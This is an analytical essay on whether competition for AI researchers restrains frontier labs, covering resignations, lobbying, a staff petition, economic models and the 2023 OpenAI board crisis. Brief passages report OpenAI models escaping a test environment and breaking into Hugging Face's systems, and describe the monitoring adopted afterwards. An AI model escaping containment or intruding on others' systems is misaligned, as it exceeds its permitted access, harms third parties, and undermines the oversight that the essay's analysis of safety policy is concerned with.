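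The people who stayed didn't necessarily give anything up. Two researchers might each have $15 million in Anthropic shares and an offer of $60 million from Meta. If one expects the shares to become five times as valuable, staying is worth $75 million and is the selfish choice. If the other expects them only to double, he gives up $30 million by staying. Both would appear in Zeki's data as having stayed, and Amodei could honestly say that either turned Meta down.

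So some people left OpenAI for money, as did about a fifth of those who left DeepMind over the following year. Few seem to have left Anthropic for money, where belief in the mission and fast-rising shares both gave people a reason to stay. Meta's ratio of three hires per departure suggests that it could not rely on money to keep its own staff either, although without a growth rate we can't tell how many people were leaving.

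If Amodei is right that the mission kept people at Anthropic, the company has more to lose from betraying it than one that pays staff their full market price. That would make Anthropic the industry's best case for the view that competition for workers restrains a lab. The strength of that restraint would depend on what staff think the mission requires. Coxon said his colleagues understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Staff who believe this would object to careless testing, but they might object just as strongly to a pause that let OpenAI get ahead.

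### The argument over staying

Benton describes many safety researchers as trapped. They expect less conscientious people to take their company's place if it stops, but they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, has stayed. He publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities.

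In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at frontier labs, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

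In the letter, Bengio says that for years he believed catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time, because this let him keep doing work he loved. He suspects that researchers at the labs reason similarly. He also rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, has to reach self-improving AI first to keep it out of worse hands, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely.

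Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, since researchers inside a lab have far more information and resources than anyone outside. His letter also says that LawZero lacks time and people, and that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is recruiting for LawZero, so he has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, though that doesn't make him wrong.

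Whether a safety researcher should leave depends largely on who would replace them and what their resignation would lead to. Imagine five labs, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident. A good safety researcher lowers the chance at one lab to 4.8%, and the likely replacement would lower it only to 4.9%. Leaving therefore adds 0.1 percentage points of risk at that lab. If a public resignation has a one-in-100 chance of bringing about a law that halves the risk at all five labs, it removes an average of 0.125 points in total, so the researcher should leave. If the chance is only one in 200, it removes about 0.06 points, and the researcher should stay.

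Coxon's resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Sanders may have planned the bill anyway. The next researcher to resign will probably get less attention, unless they reveal something new.

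Coxon's job also made his choice easier than Benton's. Pretraining researchers make models more capable, so when one leaves, the race slows a little, even if the departure attracts no attention. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab keeps building with less help on safety. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for the people whose work has the least to do with safety, but they are probably the least likely to follow his advice.

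Some researchers who stay don't try to influence the company. Coxon told Time, in an interview that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Their managers have little reason to fear losing them. But in July more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, publicly asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

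## Have AI labs changed course to keep their researchers?

Researchers who stay at a lab can try to change its policies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had "extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other labs because such people are so scarce. There is good evidence that staff helped end one executive's political donations. There is much less evidence that fear of losing staff changed OpenAI's position on state laws, and almost none that this fear changed what any lab trains or releases.

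### How to recognise the fear of losing staff

When a company does what its researchers want, competition for workers is responsible only if managers feared resignations. The researchers may instead have persuaded the managers that a model was dangerous, which they could do without job offers from rivals. Or the company may have been responding to customers, politicians or an embarrassing accident.

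The best evidence would be an internal document in which managers weigh a decision against the staff they might lose. Executives' statements about retention would also help, especially if made before the decision. So would a comparison of labs that face the same politics and similar accidents, if those with the most to lose from resignations were more restrained. Dates can at least rule out some causes, such as an accident that happened after the decision.

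An unnamed OpenAI investor made the most direct statement about retention, telling Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. The fall in Google's shares after Shazeer and Jumper left suggests that investors have good reason to watch retention. But the investor did not say that any chief executive had made a particular decision to retain researchers.

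Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports second-hand that Dario Amodei worries about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. He evidently cares what kind of people he hires, but that doesn't mean he has changed a policy to attract them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives the company's policy positions. If that is true, researchers could still have a lot of influence, since they tell executives what the technology can do. They would have that influence even if none of them could get a job elsewhere.

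### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The group said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in both 2025 and 2026.

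The Brockmans made the first donation. In February 2026 the group told The New York Times that the second would come by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Some OpenAI employees had criticised the money as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a meeting in May, employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the group. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

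On 1 June OpenAI announced in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it, and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the announcement for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Ten days after the announcement, Brockman told staff on Slack, the company's messaging system, that he had no plans to donate more "at this time" and that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The public learned of this only when the Times reported it on 30 September.

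Of all the evidence on OpenAI's changes of policy, Brockman's message comes closest to an internal document that reveals a motive. He was writing to employees and said he regretted the effect on them. He didn't mention resignations, and "distraction" may only mean that people were arguing instead of working. But lost effort still hurts the company even if everyone stays, as in Besley and Ghatak's model.

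Customers were angry too. Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. By mid-June a campaign called QuitGPT counted 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). If one in ten of them had been paying $20 a month and canceled, OpenAI would have lost about $17 million a year in sales, roughly the cost of replacing 17 researchers at $1 million each.

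The dates don't show which group mattered more. The second donation was already late at the end of March, so Brockman may have had doubts before staff confronted Lehane at the May meeting. Stan reports that in July some employees also promised a total of over $200,000 of their own money to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. This seems the most reasonable reading, although the Alliance had an interest in claiming a victory for its supporters.

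Brockman's decision cost OpenAI nothing, because the money was his. It also did little to stop the campaign against regulation, since Leading the Future had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on top of the Brockmans' first $25 million.

### OpenAI and the state laws

OpenAI researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. Curi's examples are a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent auditing in California, which OpenAI supported "at the 11th hour".

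| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI opposes SB 53, a California law on transparency and protection for whistleblowers |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse SB 315 in Illinois before the legislature passes it |
| July 2026 | OpenAI says its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
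| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI endorses four more California bills |

The Illinois endorsement is the most interesting for the theory. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) dates it to before the May vote, so the Hugging Face accident, which happened later, can't explain it. The law also requires more than transparency, since independent auditors must check the companies' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

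Staff may well have pushed for the endorsement, but OpenAI also had a strategic reason to give it. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough states adopt similar rules, Congress can turn them into a national standard. A lab that expects regulation would rather follow one familiar set of rules than fifty different ones. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it in their favour.

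Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, treats the choice between state and federal law as tactical. While OpenAI was praising state laws, a super PAC its president had funded was trying to have them overridden.

The July accident is a good explanation for why OpenAI asked California in August to require companies to monitor their most capable models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development. Both requests address what went wrong in July. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* that the company itself referred to "recent incidents".

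Lehane announced the September endorsements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Lehane describes these two bills as creating a supply of trustworthy auditors without requiring any lab to hire one. The other two cover chatbots for children and screening orders for synthetic DNA. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether the governor signed them.

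Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered after a recent jump in its models' capabilities. He also cited an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution" a few days earlier. So at least one researcher influenced the announcement. But Pachocki is also a senior executive, and Lehane presented the essay as a warning about the technology and did not mention keeping staff.

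The coming election gave OpenAI another motive. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Lehane's team had been stockpiling policy proposals since August to publish after the November midterms. Democrats were expected to win the House and to be harder on AI companies. The proposals included mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. Lehane again said that OpenAI's priorities were a response to advancing capabilities. Meta was also building closer ties with Democrats at the time, so a lab can evidently adapt to a change in politics without a staff revolt forcing it to, although building ties with a party is much easier than accepting an audit.

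One person outside the company, a source close to the Trump administration, complained to Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" it and that it no longer led on policy. This mildly supports the employees' account, because the source disliked the result. But the source was guessing at OpenAI's internal politics from Washington, and a White House official told Curi that the company had been an incredible partner.

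That leaves the employees' account as the main evidence that staff changed OpenAI's position on state laws. People who campaign for a change tend to overestimate their part in it. They may still be right, and the Illinois endorsement is the case that is hardest to explain as coincidence.

### The petition to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a petition, which later reached 1,171 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control.

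The signers addressed the government and asked nothing of their employers, arguing that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. In a comment outside the petition, John Schulman, an OpenAI founder who had since become chief scientist of another AI company, said he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

Many of the people a staff protest would normally target signed the petition themselves, including Amodei, Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it almost at once. Two weeks before, Demis Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. The petition is therefore poor evidence that staff forced managers to do anything. Some critics suspected that leading labs had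 lost ground and wanted regulators to change the rules.

The Hugging Face break-in had become public only a week before. An accident that frightens researchers also frightens their managers, so both could call for caution at the same time without either influencing the other.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Labs also released some models to selected partners first and delayed others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing new models, and companies adopted the milder word "pacing" for what they were doing.

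The accident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company, seems a better explanation for the lab's pause than pressure from staff. Staff pressure should have been at least as likely to make Anthropic pause, since its employees had signed the same petition and it probably has more to lose than any other lab if they stop believing in the mission. But Anthropic didn't pause, and said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The comparison isn't perfect, because every major lab had reported some kind of cyber incident that summer.

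A comparison with Meta gives the theory more support. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, publicly opposed the petition's approach on the day it appeared, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed. Researchers who joined Meta for its huge pay offers are probably less likely to leave over the mission, so Zuckerberg would risk less by disagreeing with his researchers than Altman or Amodei would by disagreeing with theirs. But Zuckerberg may think that the others exaggerate the danger, in which case he would have said the same thing even with a more idealistic staff.

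### Changes in lobbying and changes in training

Most of the changes in 2026 were in lobbying: an expected donation that wasn't made, and support for several bills and a petition. OpenAI also promised more disclosure. Lehane wrote that it was developing a system for reporting serious cases in which its models act against people's intentions, and that companies should have to notify anyone whose systems their models break into.

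Some changes did affect how OpenAI trains and uses its models. Besides the August pause, Lehane lists stronger isolation of research systems and more monitoring during training and testing. OpenAI also began to monitor everything a model called Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required tests of its behaviour before more employees could use it. These changes are more substantial than an endorsement, but a company would also make them after its models had escaped from a test. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI adopted them to keep its researchers.

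Even if managers fear losing staff, they would probably change their lobbying first, because that is much cheaper. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose losing one of them would cost a lab $200 million, a new law would cost the lab $10 million a year, and the lab's endorsement would make the law 20 percentage points more likely to pass. Endorsing the law then has an expected cost of $2 million a year, which is worth paying if it reduces the chance of losing that researcher by just one percentage point.

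Delaying the main model by a month would cost the hypothetical lab at least $92 million. To justify that cost, the delay would have to reduce the chance of losing the researcher by 46 percentage points. At the high estimate of $830 million, it would have to prevent the loss of more than four such researchers. The changes labs have made have mostly been to their lobbying, but an endorsement is just as cheap a way to please voters or customers as it is to please researchers, so we can't tell from these changes whom the labs were trying to please.

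A lab's support for a law can have lasting effects even if the lab gives up little by offering it. The Illinois law will require annual audits however OpenAI's staff or managers feel by then, and OpenAI can't delete it the way Google could delete the promises in its AI principles. The law also applies to OpenAI's large competitors, so a lab that complies doesn't lose business to a less careful rival.

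A law can appeal to people who want their own company to be more careful but fear that others would overtake it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were asking governments and competitors for restraint they felt unable to exercise alone. Researchers who can't persuade their lab to delay a model may therefore achieve more by getting it to support a strict law, provided the law passes and the lab hasn't weakened it first.

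## Can competition for talent make a firm's conduct worse?

Competition for able people can make a firm behave worse, either through the pay it offers to attract them or through what those people believe in. In November 2023, the scarcity of researchers helped OpenAI's staff defeat a board that was trying to oversee the chief executive, although in 2026 it seems to have pushed the company towards accepting regulation.

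### Bonuses for what managers can measure

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, show that firms competing for able staff may offer such large bonuses for easily measured work that people neglect work that is harder to measure. At a bank, for example, advisers may focus on selling loans, which are easy to count, and neglect to warn customers about the risks, which is harder to track.

Each worker in their model has two tasks. One produces something the firm can measure, such as sales. The other, called care here, is work that is hard to measure, such as managing risks, helping colleagues and being honest with customers. The firm can pay a bonus only for measured output, so workers put effort into care only because they want to. Effort on one task makes the other more tiring, so a bigger bonus draws effort away from care.

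To put numbers on this, let *a* be effort on care and *b* effort on measured output. The worker gets satisfaction worth *v* from each unit of care and a bonus of *y* for each unit of output, and the effort costs *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives

*a* = (*v* − *y*/2)/0.75 and *b* = (*y* − *v*/2)/0.75.

Suppose *v* is 0.7, and the firm gains 1 from each unit of care and each unit of output. A bonus of 0.5 then maximizes the combined gain of firm and worker. Before counting what effort adds, the able third of workers produce 0.5 units of output each, while the ordinary workers produce 0.2. Firms compete until they make no profit, but they can't tell who is able before hiring.

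| | Ordinary workers | Able workers, if firms could recognise them | Able workers, when firms can't recognise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per unit of output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fixed salary | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Total pay | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Effort on measured output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Effort on care | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Able workers would be better off with the pay package in the middle column, but no firm can offer it, because ordinary workers would also apply for the salary of 0.95 and the firm would lose 0.15 on each one it hired. So firms cut the fixed salary and raise the bonus until the job appeals only to people who produce a lot. Able workers end up with higher pay and take a third less care.

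This reduces the combined gain of firm and worker by 0.06 for each able worker. If each unit of care also saves customers or taxpayers 2, they lose 0.4, more than six times as much. A firm that wanted its staff to be more careful could not simply lower the bonus, because competitors would then hire away its best workers.

An employer with no competitors would distort pay in the opposite direction. It would cut the ordinary workers' bonus to about 0.39, making their job less attractive to able workers so that it could pay the able workers less. Ordinary workers would then take slightly more care than before. The average loss per worker would be about 0.006, compared with 0.02 under full competition.

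Bénabou and Tirole find that as competition increases, the total gain first rises and then falls, so some competition is better than none. The problem disappears if care doesn't matter or if firms can recognise able applicants. People who value care more will also take more of it, whatever the bonus. If *v* were 0.85 instead of 0.7, able workers would put 0.6 into care even with the bonus of 0.8. That is a good reason for a firm to hire people who share a mission of treating customers well, but the model gives every worker the same *v*, so it doesn't cover how firms might find them.

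The main real-world example is banking before the 2008 crisis. Bénabou and Tirole quote Mihir Desai's *The Incentive Bubble* (2012), which describes how investment banks lost their best people to better-paid jobs at hedge funds. The banks responded by taking on riskier business and paying some traders the way hedge funds did. Between 1998 and 2006, the share of the major investment banks' revenue that came from trading with their own money grew from less than 20% to 45%. This fits the theory, but such trading was also very profitable for most of those years, which is a simpler reason for banks to do more of it.

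A regulator could cap bonuses. In the model, a cap of 0.5 solves the problem completely because every firm then offers everyone the same contract. But firms may find other ways to attract able people, such as letting them do outside work or leave on easier terms. If these rewards are wasteful enough, the cap can leave everyone worse off. A small tax on total pay always helps because it narrows the gap in take-home pay between able and ordinary workers, so firms need smaller bonuses to keep ordinary applicants away.

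The same could happen at an AI lab if a researcher's pay depends on how well a model scores and how soon it is ready, since both are much easier to measure than how thorough a safety test is. The effect would be weaker where researchers are paid mostly in shares of the whole company, as at Anthropic, because a serious accident would lower the value of everyone's shares.

### Recruiting on patriotism

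A mission need not benefit outsiders, and some firms recruit people who believe in work that others consider harmful. Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens, founders of the military drone and surveillance start-up Anduril, wrote in The Washington Post in August 2018 that Silicon Valley should stop ostracising the military. Google had given up Project Maven two months earlier. Shield AI, which builds software to fly military aircraft without a pilot, describes its mission as protecting service members and civilians. In 2025 the data company Palantir put up posters at American universities telling students that the West faced a moment of reckoning.

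An engineer who finds online advertising pointless may accept lower pay to build something that protects soldiers. The size of the pay cut is unclear, because defense companies also offer shares that may become very valuable.

Workers who believe in a harmful product can lead a firm to keep it when it would otherwise drop it. Suppose success is worth 0.5 to the employer and 0.3 to a worker who believes in the company's weapons. The company also has civilian customers who dislike one of the weapons, and dropping it would make success worth 0.6 to the employer. If the worker cared only about money, the employer would drop it. But if dropping it reduces the worker's value to 0.1, the total falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the employer does better to keep the weapon.

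Patriotic recruits at one company also make employee protests at others less effective. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million to expand the system. A company whose staff wanted to do such work could take it on without paying them extra to overcome moral objections.

Luckey and many of his employees would reject the word "harmful". They believe that better weapons deter attacks, and that a drone that shoots down missiles over a city saves lives. Someone who agrees will think patriotic recruiting improved Anduril's conduct and the petition against Maven made Google's worse. The economic models can't settle this disagreement, because they predict only how workers' values affect a firm.

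Patriotic staff may still restrain a defence firm in some ways. An engineer who joined to protect a democracy would probably object to selling the same drones to a dictator, or to using them against protesters at home. Such staff are also likely to care whether a weapon works properly and hits the right target. A firm that depends on them therefore risks losing them over those abuses, even if they never object to making weapons.

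### Staying ahead for the good of the world

AI researchers disagree about harm in a similar way, but almost everyone involved claims to want the same thing. Two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, another former Anthropic employee gave a fuller account of why people who fear AI might help speed it up.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he still believes that the company's founders were sincere and that it selects altruistic people.

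He thinks this altruism is part of the problem. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have a moral reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify dropping a safety measure that would slow it down. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

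Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the AI race by building more capable models, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese labs, which train their own models on its models' outputs. He also thinks its distrust of competitors has made cooperation harder. Anthropic's case for pushing ahead depends on other companies being worse, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. An employee who starts to trust OpenAI has to wonder whether their own work was necessary. Zarkesh writes that he did not fully see his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

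Dario Amodei defends working at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which safety advances at the leading companies spread to the others, as IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

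Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, its openness about safety and its work with politicians on regulation. He says it recently made sacrifices by bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the start of training for its next frontier model, and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. At the start of December, Amodei announced measures to slow work on the next generation of models. These decisions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic's staff will always put staying ahead first.

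Anthropic's effect on the risk of disaster depends largely on how much it makes other companies rush. Suppose that without Anthropic, a less careful company would build the first superhuman AI, with a 6% chance of disaster. Suppose also that Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, and that its chance of disaster would be 4%. If Anthropic doesn't affect anyone's speed, its presence lowers the overall risk from 6% to 5%. If competition makes both companies rush and adds one percentage point to each figure, the overall risk returns to 6%. If it adds two points, the overall risk rises to 7%, which is higher than it would be without Anthropic.

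Nobody can measure that addition. Zarkesh saw the company from the inside, but he can't know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without the company, and both had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Someone who has just left an employer is also likely to judge it more harshly than those who stayed.

Even if Anthropic does reduce the risk, it may have a duty to do more. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in the belief that you can do it more safely than others, but argues that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, besides making their own models safer, Anthropic's staff would have to press the company to seek an agreement with its competitors, as Zarkesh wants, even if Anthropic lost its lead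 as a result.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

AI researchers' strongest use of leverage so far was against the board responsible for restraining their company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the board's duty was to see that the company's technology benefited humanity, not to make money for investors. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work.

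Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and then to anyone who wanted to follow him. Within three days of his dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the board left.

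Very few groups of workers have had as much bargaining power as OpenAI's employees did. A well-funded company was ready to hire them, they acted together, and nobody could have replaced them in time. A share sale then under way valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and most of that value would have gone with them. The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract in 2026 were a small minority and had no comparable offer.

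OpenAI's board had the role that Besley and Ghatak give to trustees and could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run an AI company without researchers. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was an extreme form of competition for talent, and it let them overrule the board. Later boards will know that most of the staff may leave if they dismiss a popular chief executive.

The share sale gave most employees a large financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of the board. Someone with shares worth $2 million at the sale price stood to lose most of that if the company fell apart. Altman's return made the sale much more likely to go ahead, as it did early the next year. Anyone who refused to sign would also have had to justify it to almost all of their colleagues.

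Money was probably not their only motive. Many employees admired Altman and believed that OpenAI under his leadership was good for the world. They wrote that the board had undermined the company's mission. The board had given them no example of what Altman had done wrong, so their opposition was understandable. Both self-interest and loyalty were reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which motive was stronger.

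People also dispute whether the board was protecting the public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. If the review was right, the staff may have prevented a mistake, but they did so without knowing whether the board had good grounds, and by threatening to take their work to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen it.

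### Charity and cheating

Good works can also make people feel entitled to behave badly, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A dieter who skips lunch may feel free to eat a large dessert. Similarly, someone who works for a generous company may feel they have already done their share of good.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people for real work to test how an employer's charitable giving affects workers' conduct. When the employer gave to charity, the share of workers who shirked their main duties rose by 24% in relative terms. For example, if 20 in every 100 people had shirked without the charity, about 25 would have done so with it.

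A 2017 version of the research, with more than 3,000 workers, found an increase of 20%. According to Quartz, that version made cheating easy. Workers transcribed images and got 10% of their pay before they started, and they could mark an image as illegible and still be paid for it. Some of them read that the employer would give money to the education programmes of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

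The wording made a difference. When the employer said it was donating "on behalf of the workers", the share who cheated was 30% higher than among people who read nothing about charity, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. This fits moral licensing, since the phrase invites workers to take credit for the gift. In another part of the research, cheating rose by 25% when the employer moved 5% of workers' wages to charity, and by 53% when it moved 29%. But those workers also earned less, so some may have cheated because they felt underpaid.

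The finding may not apply to how most companies talk about charity. Burbano and Chiles point out in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018) that in the 2017 version, the main effect was statistically significant only when the message included the words about acting on the workers' behalf. Companies more often just announce that they give to good causes.

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, used that more ordinary kind of message and got the opposite result. They hired 3,907 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to enter information into the contact forms of five interior designers' websites. The workers didn't know the researchers owned the websites and could see who had done the work. They could also earn a bonus for phoning the designers, which let the researchers catch false claims about calls.

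| What workers read about the employer | Shirked at least once | Claimed a false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its values | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| It gives 5% of its profits to the community and the environment | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| It tries to be honest, ethical and fair | 20.4% | 7.6% |

These differences are small, and most could be due to chance. After Burbano and Chiles adjusted for workers' characteristics, each message reduced shirking by about three percentage points, but the evidence for this effect was still weak. The benefit largely disappeared when workers also read that the employer might check their work, perhaps because they felt distrusted.

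One result does support moral licensing. People who volunteered or gave to charity more than the typical worker were three percentage points more likely to shirk and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. Guilt about cheating might have led them to exaggerate their good deeds, so the researchers surveyed the same people again four months later under a different name. About half replied, and the pattern held. Good deeds may therefore license bad behaviour only when people see the deeds as their own rather than their employer's.

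A firm that recruits people for their devotion to a cause can't assume that they will be more honest at work. But in both experiments the victim was the employer, and the sums were tiny. Neither tested whether staff at a charitable company become more willing to harm customers or the public. A chemist who is proud of her company's malaria programme might ask fewer questions about the company's waste, or she might complain sooner because she expects better of her employer.

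## What weakens workers' leverage, and what protects it?

The OpenAI staff who brought back Sam Altman in 2023 had jobs waiting at Microsoft, learned of his dismissal at once, and could talk freely to one another. Most workers who object to their employer's conduct lack at least one of these advantages, sometimes because the employer has removed it.

### Secrecy and internal communication

Secrecy weakens workers' leverage because they can't protest a contract they haven't heard of. Google worked on Project Maven through a contractor, and in 2026 it did not announce to staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon.

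A contract can also make it expensive for a company to give in to staff demands later. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon provide Israel's government with data centres and cloud services. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Suppose a similar contract earns $50 million a year and breaking it would cost $150 million in damages. Staff who could cost the company $60 million could have stopped it from signing. Once it has signed, they would need to threaten a loss of over $200 million to outweigh the lost earnings and damages.

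Google says its work with Israel isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But in 2022, leaked training materials showed that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Breese that she knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023.

Even when employees know about a contract, they need a way to reach each other. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that the company responded to the protest against it by cracking down on internal communication, closing its internal social network and many mailing lists.

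Some of the drop in signatures from the Maven letter to the 2026 letter may reflect fewer people hearing about the second letter, rather than a change in what Google's employees think. If one in ten employees who hear about a letter sign it, a letter that reaches 40,000 people gets 4,000 signatures and one that reaches 10,000 gets 1,000, which is close to the actual totals for the two letters.

Liguori asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She says Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". A company has good reasons to keep its staff from fighting about a war at work, but this rule also removed news about the company's own business.

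### Gag clauses and shares

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from saying that it existed.

A researcher who takes a 20% cut on a $400,000 salary for a mission gives up $80,000 a year. Losing $2 million in vested shares for speaking out would cost as much as 25 years of that pay cut, though few workers ever face so large a loss.

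Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. The threat had been effective even though OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees couldn't know that it wouldn't. Hiring also gave OpenAI a reason to drop the threat, since recruits will value shares less if the company can take them back.

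Google's clause lasted for life, though it was not tied to shares. Liguori was prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese that the prospect of a Google lawsuit was "different". She broke the clause anyway and made it public, and colleagues then found the same term in their contracts, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026).

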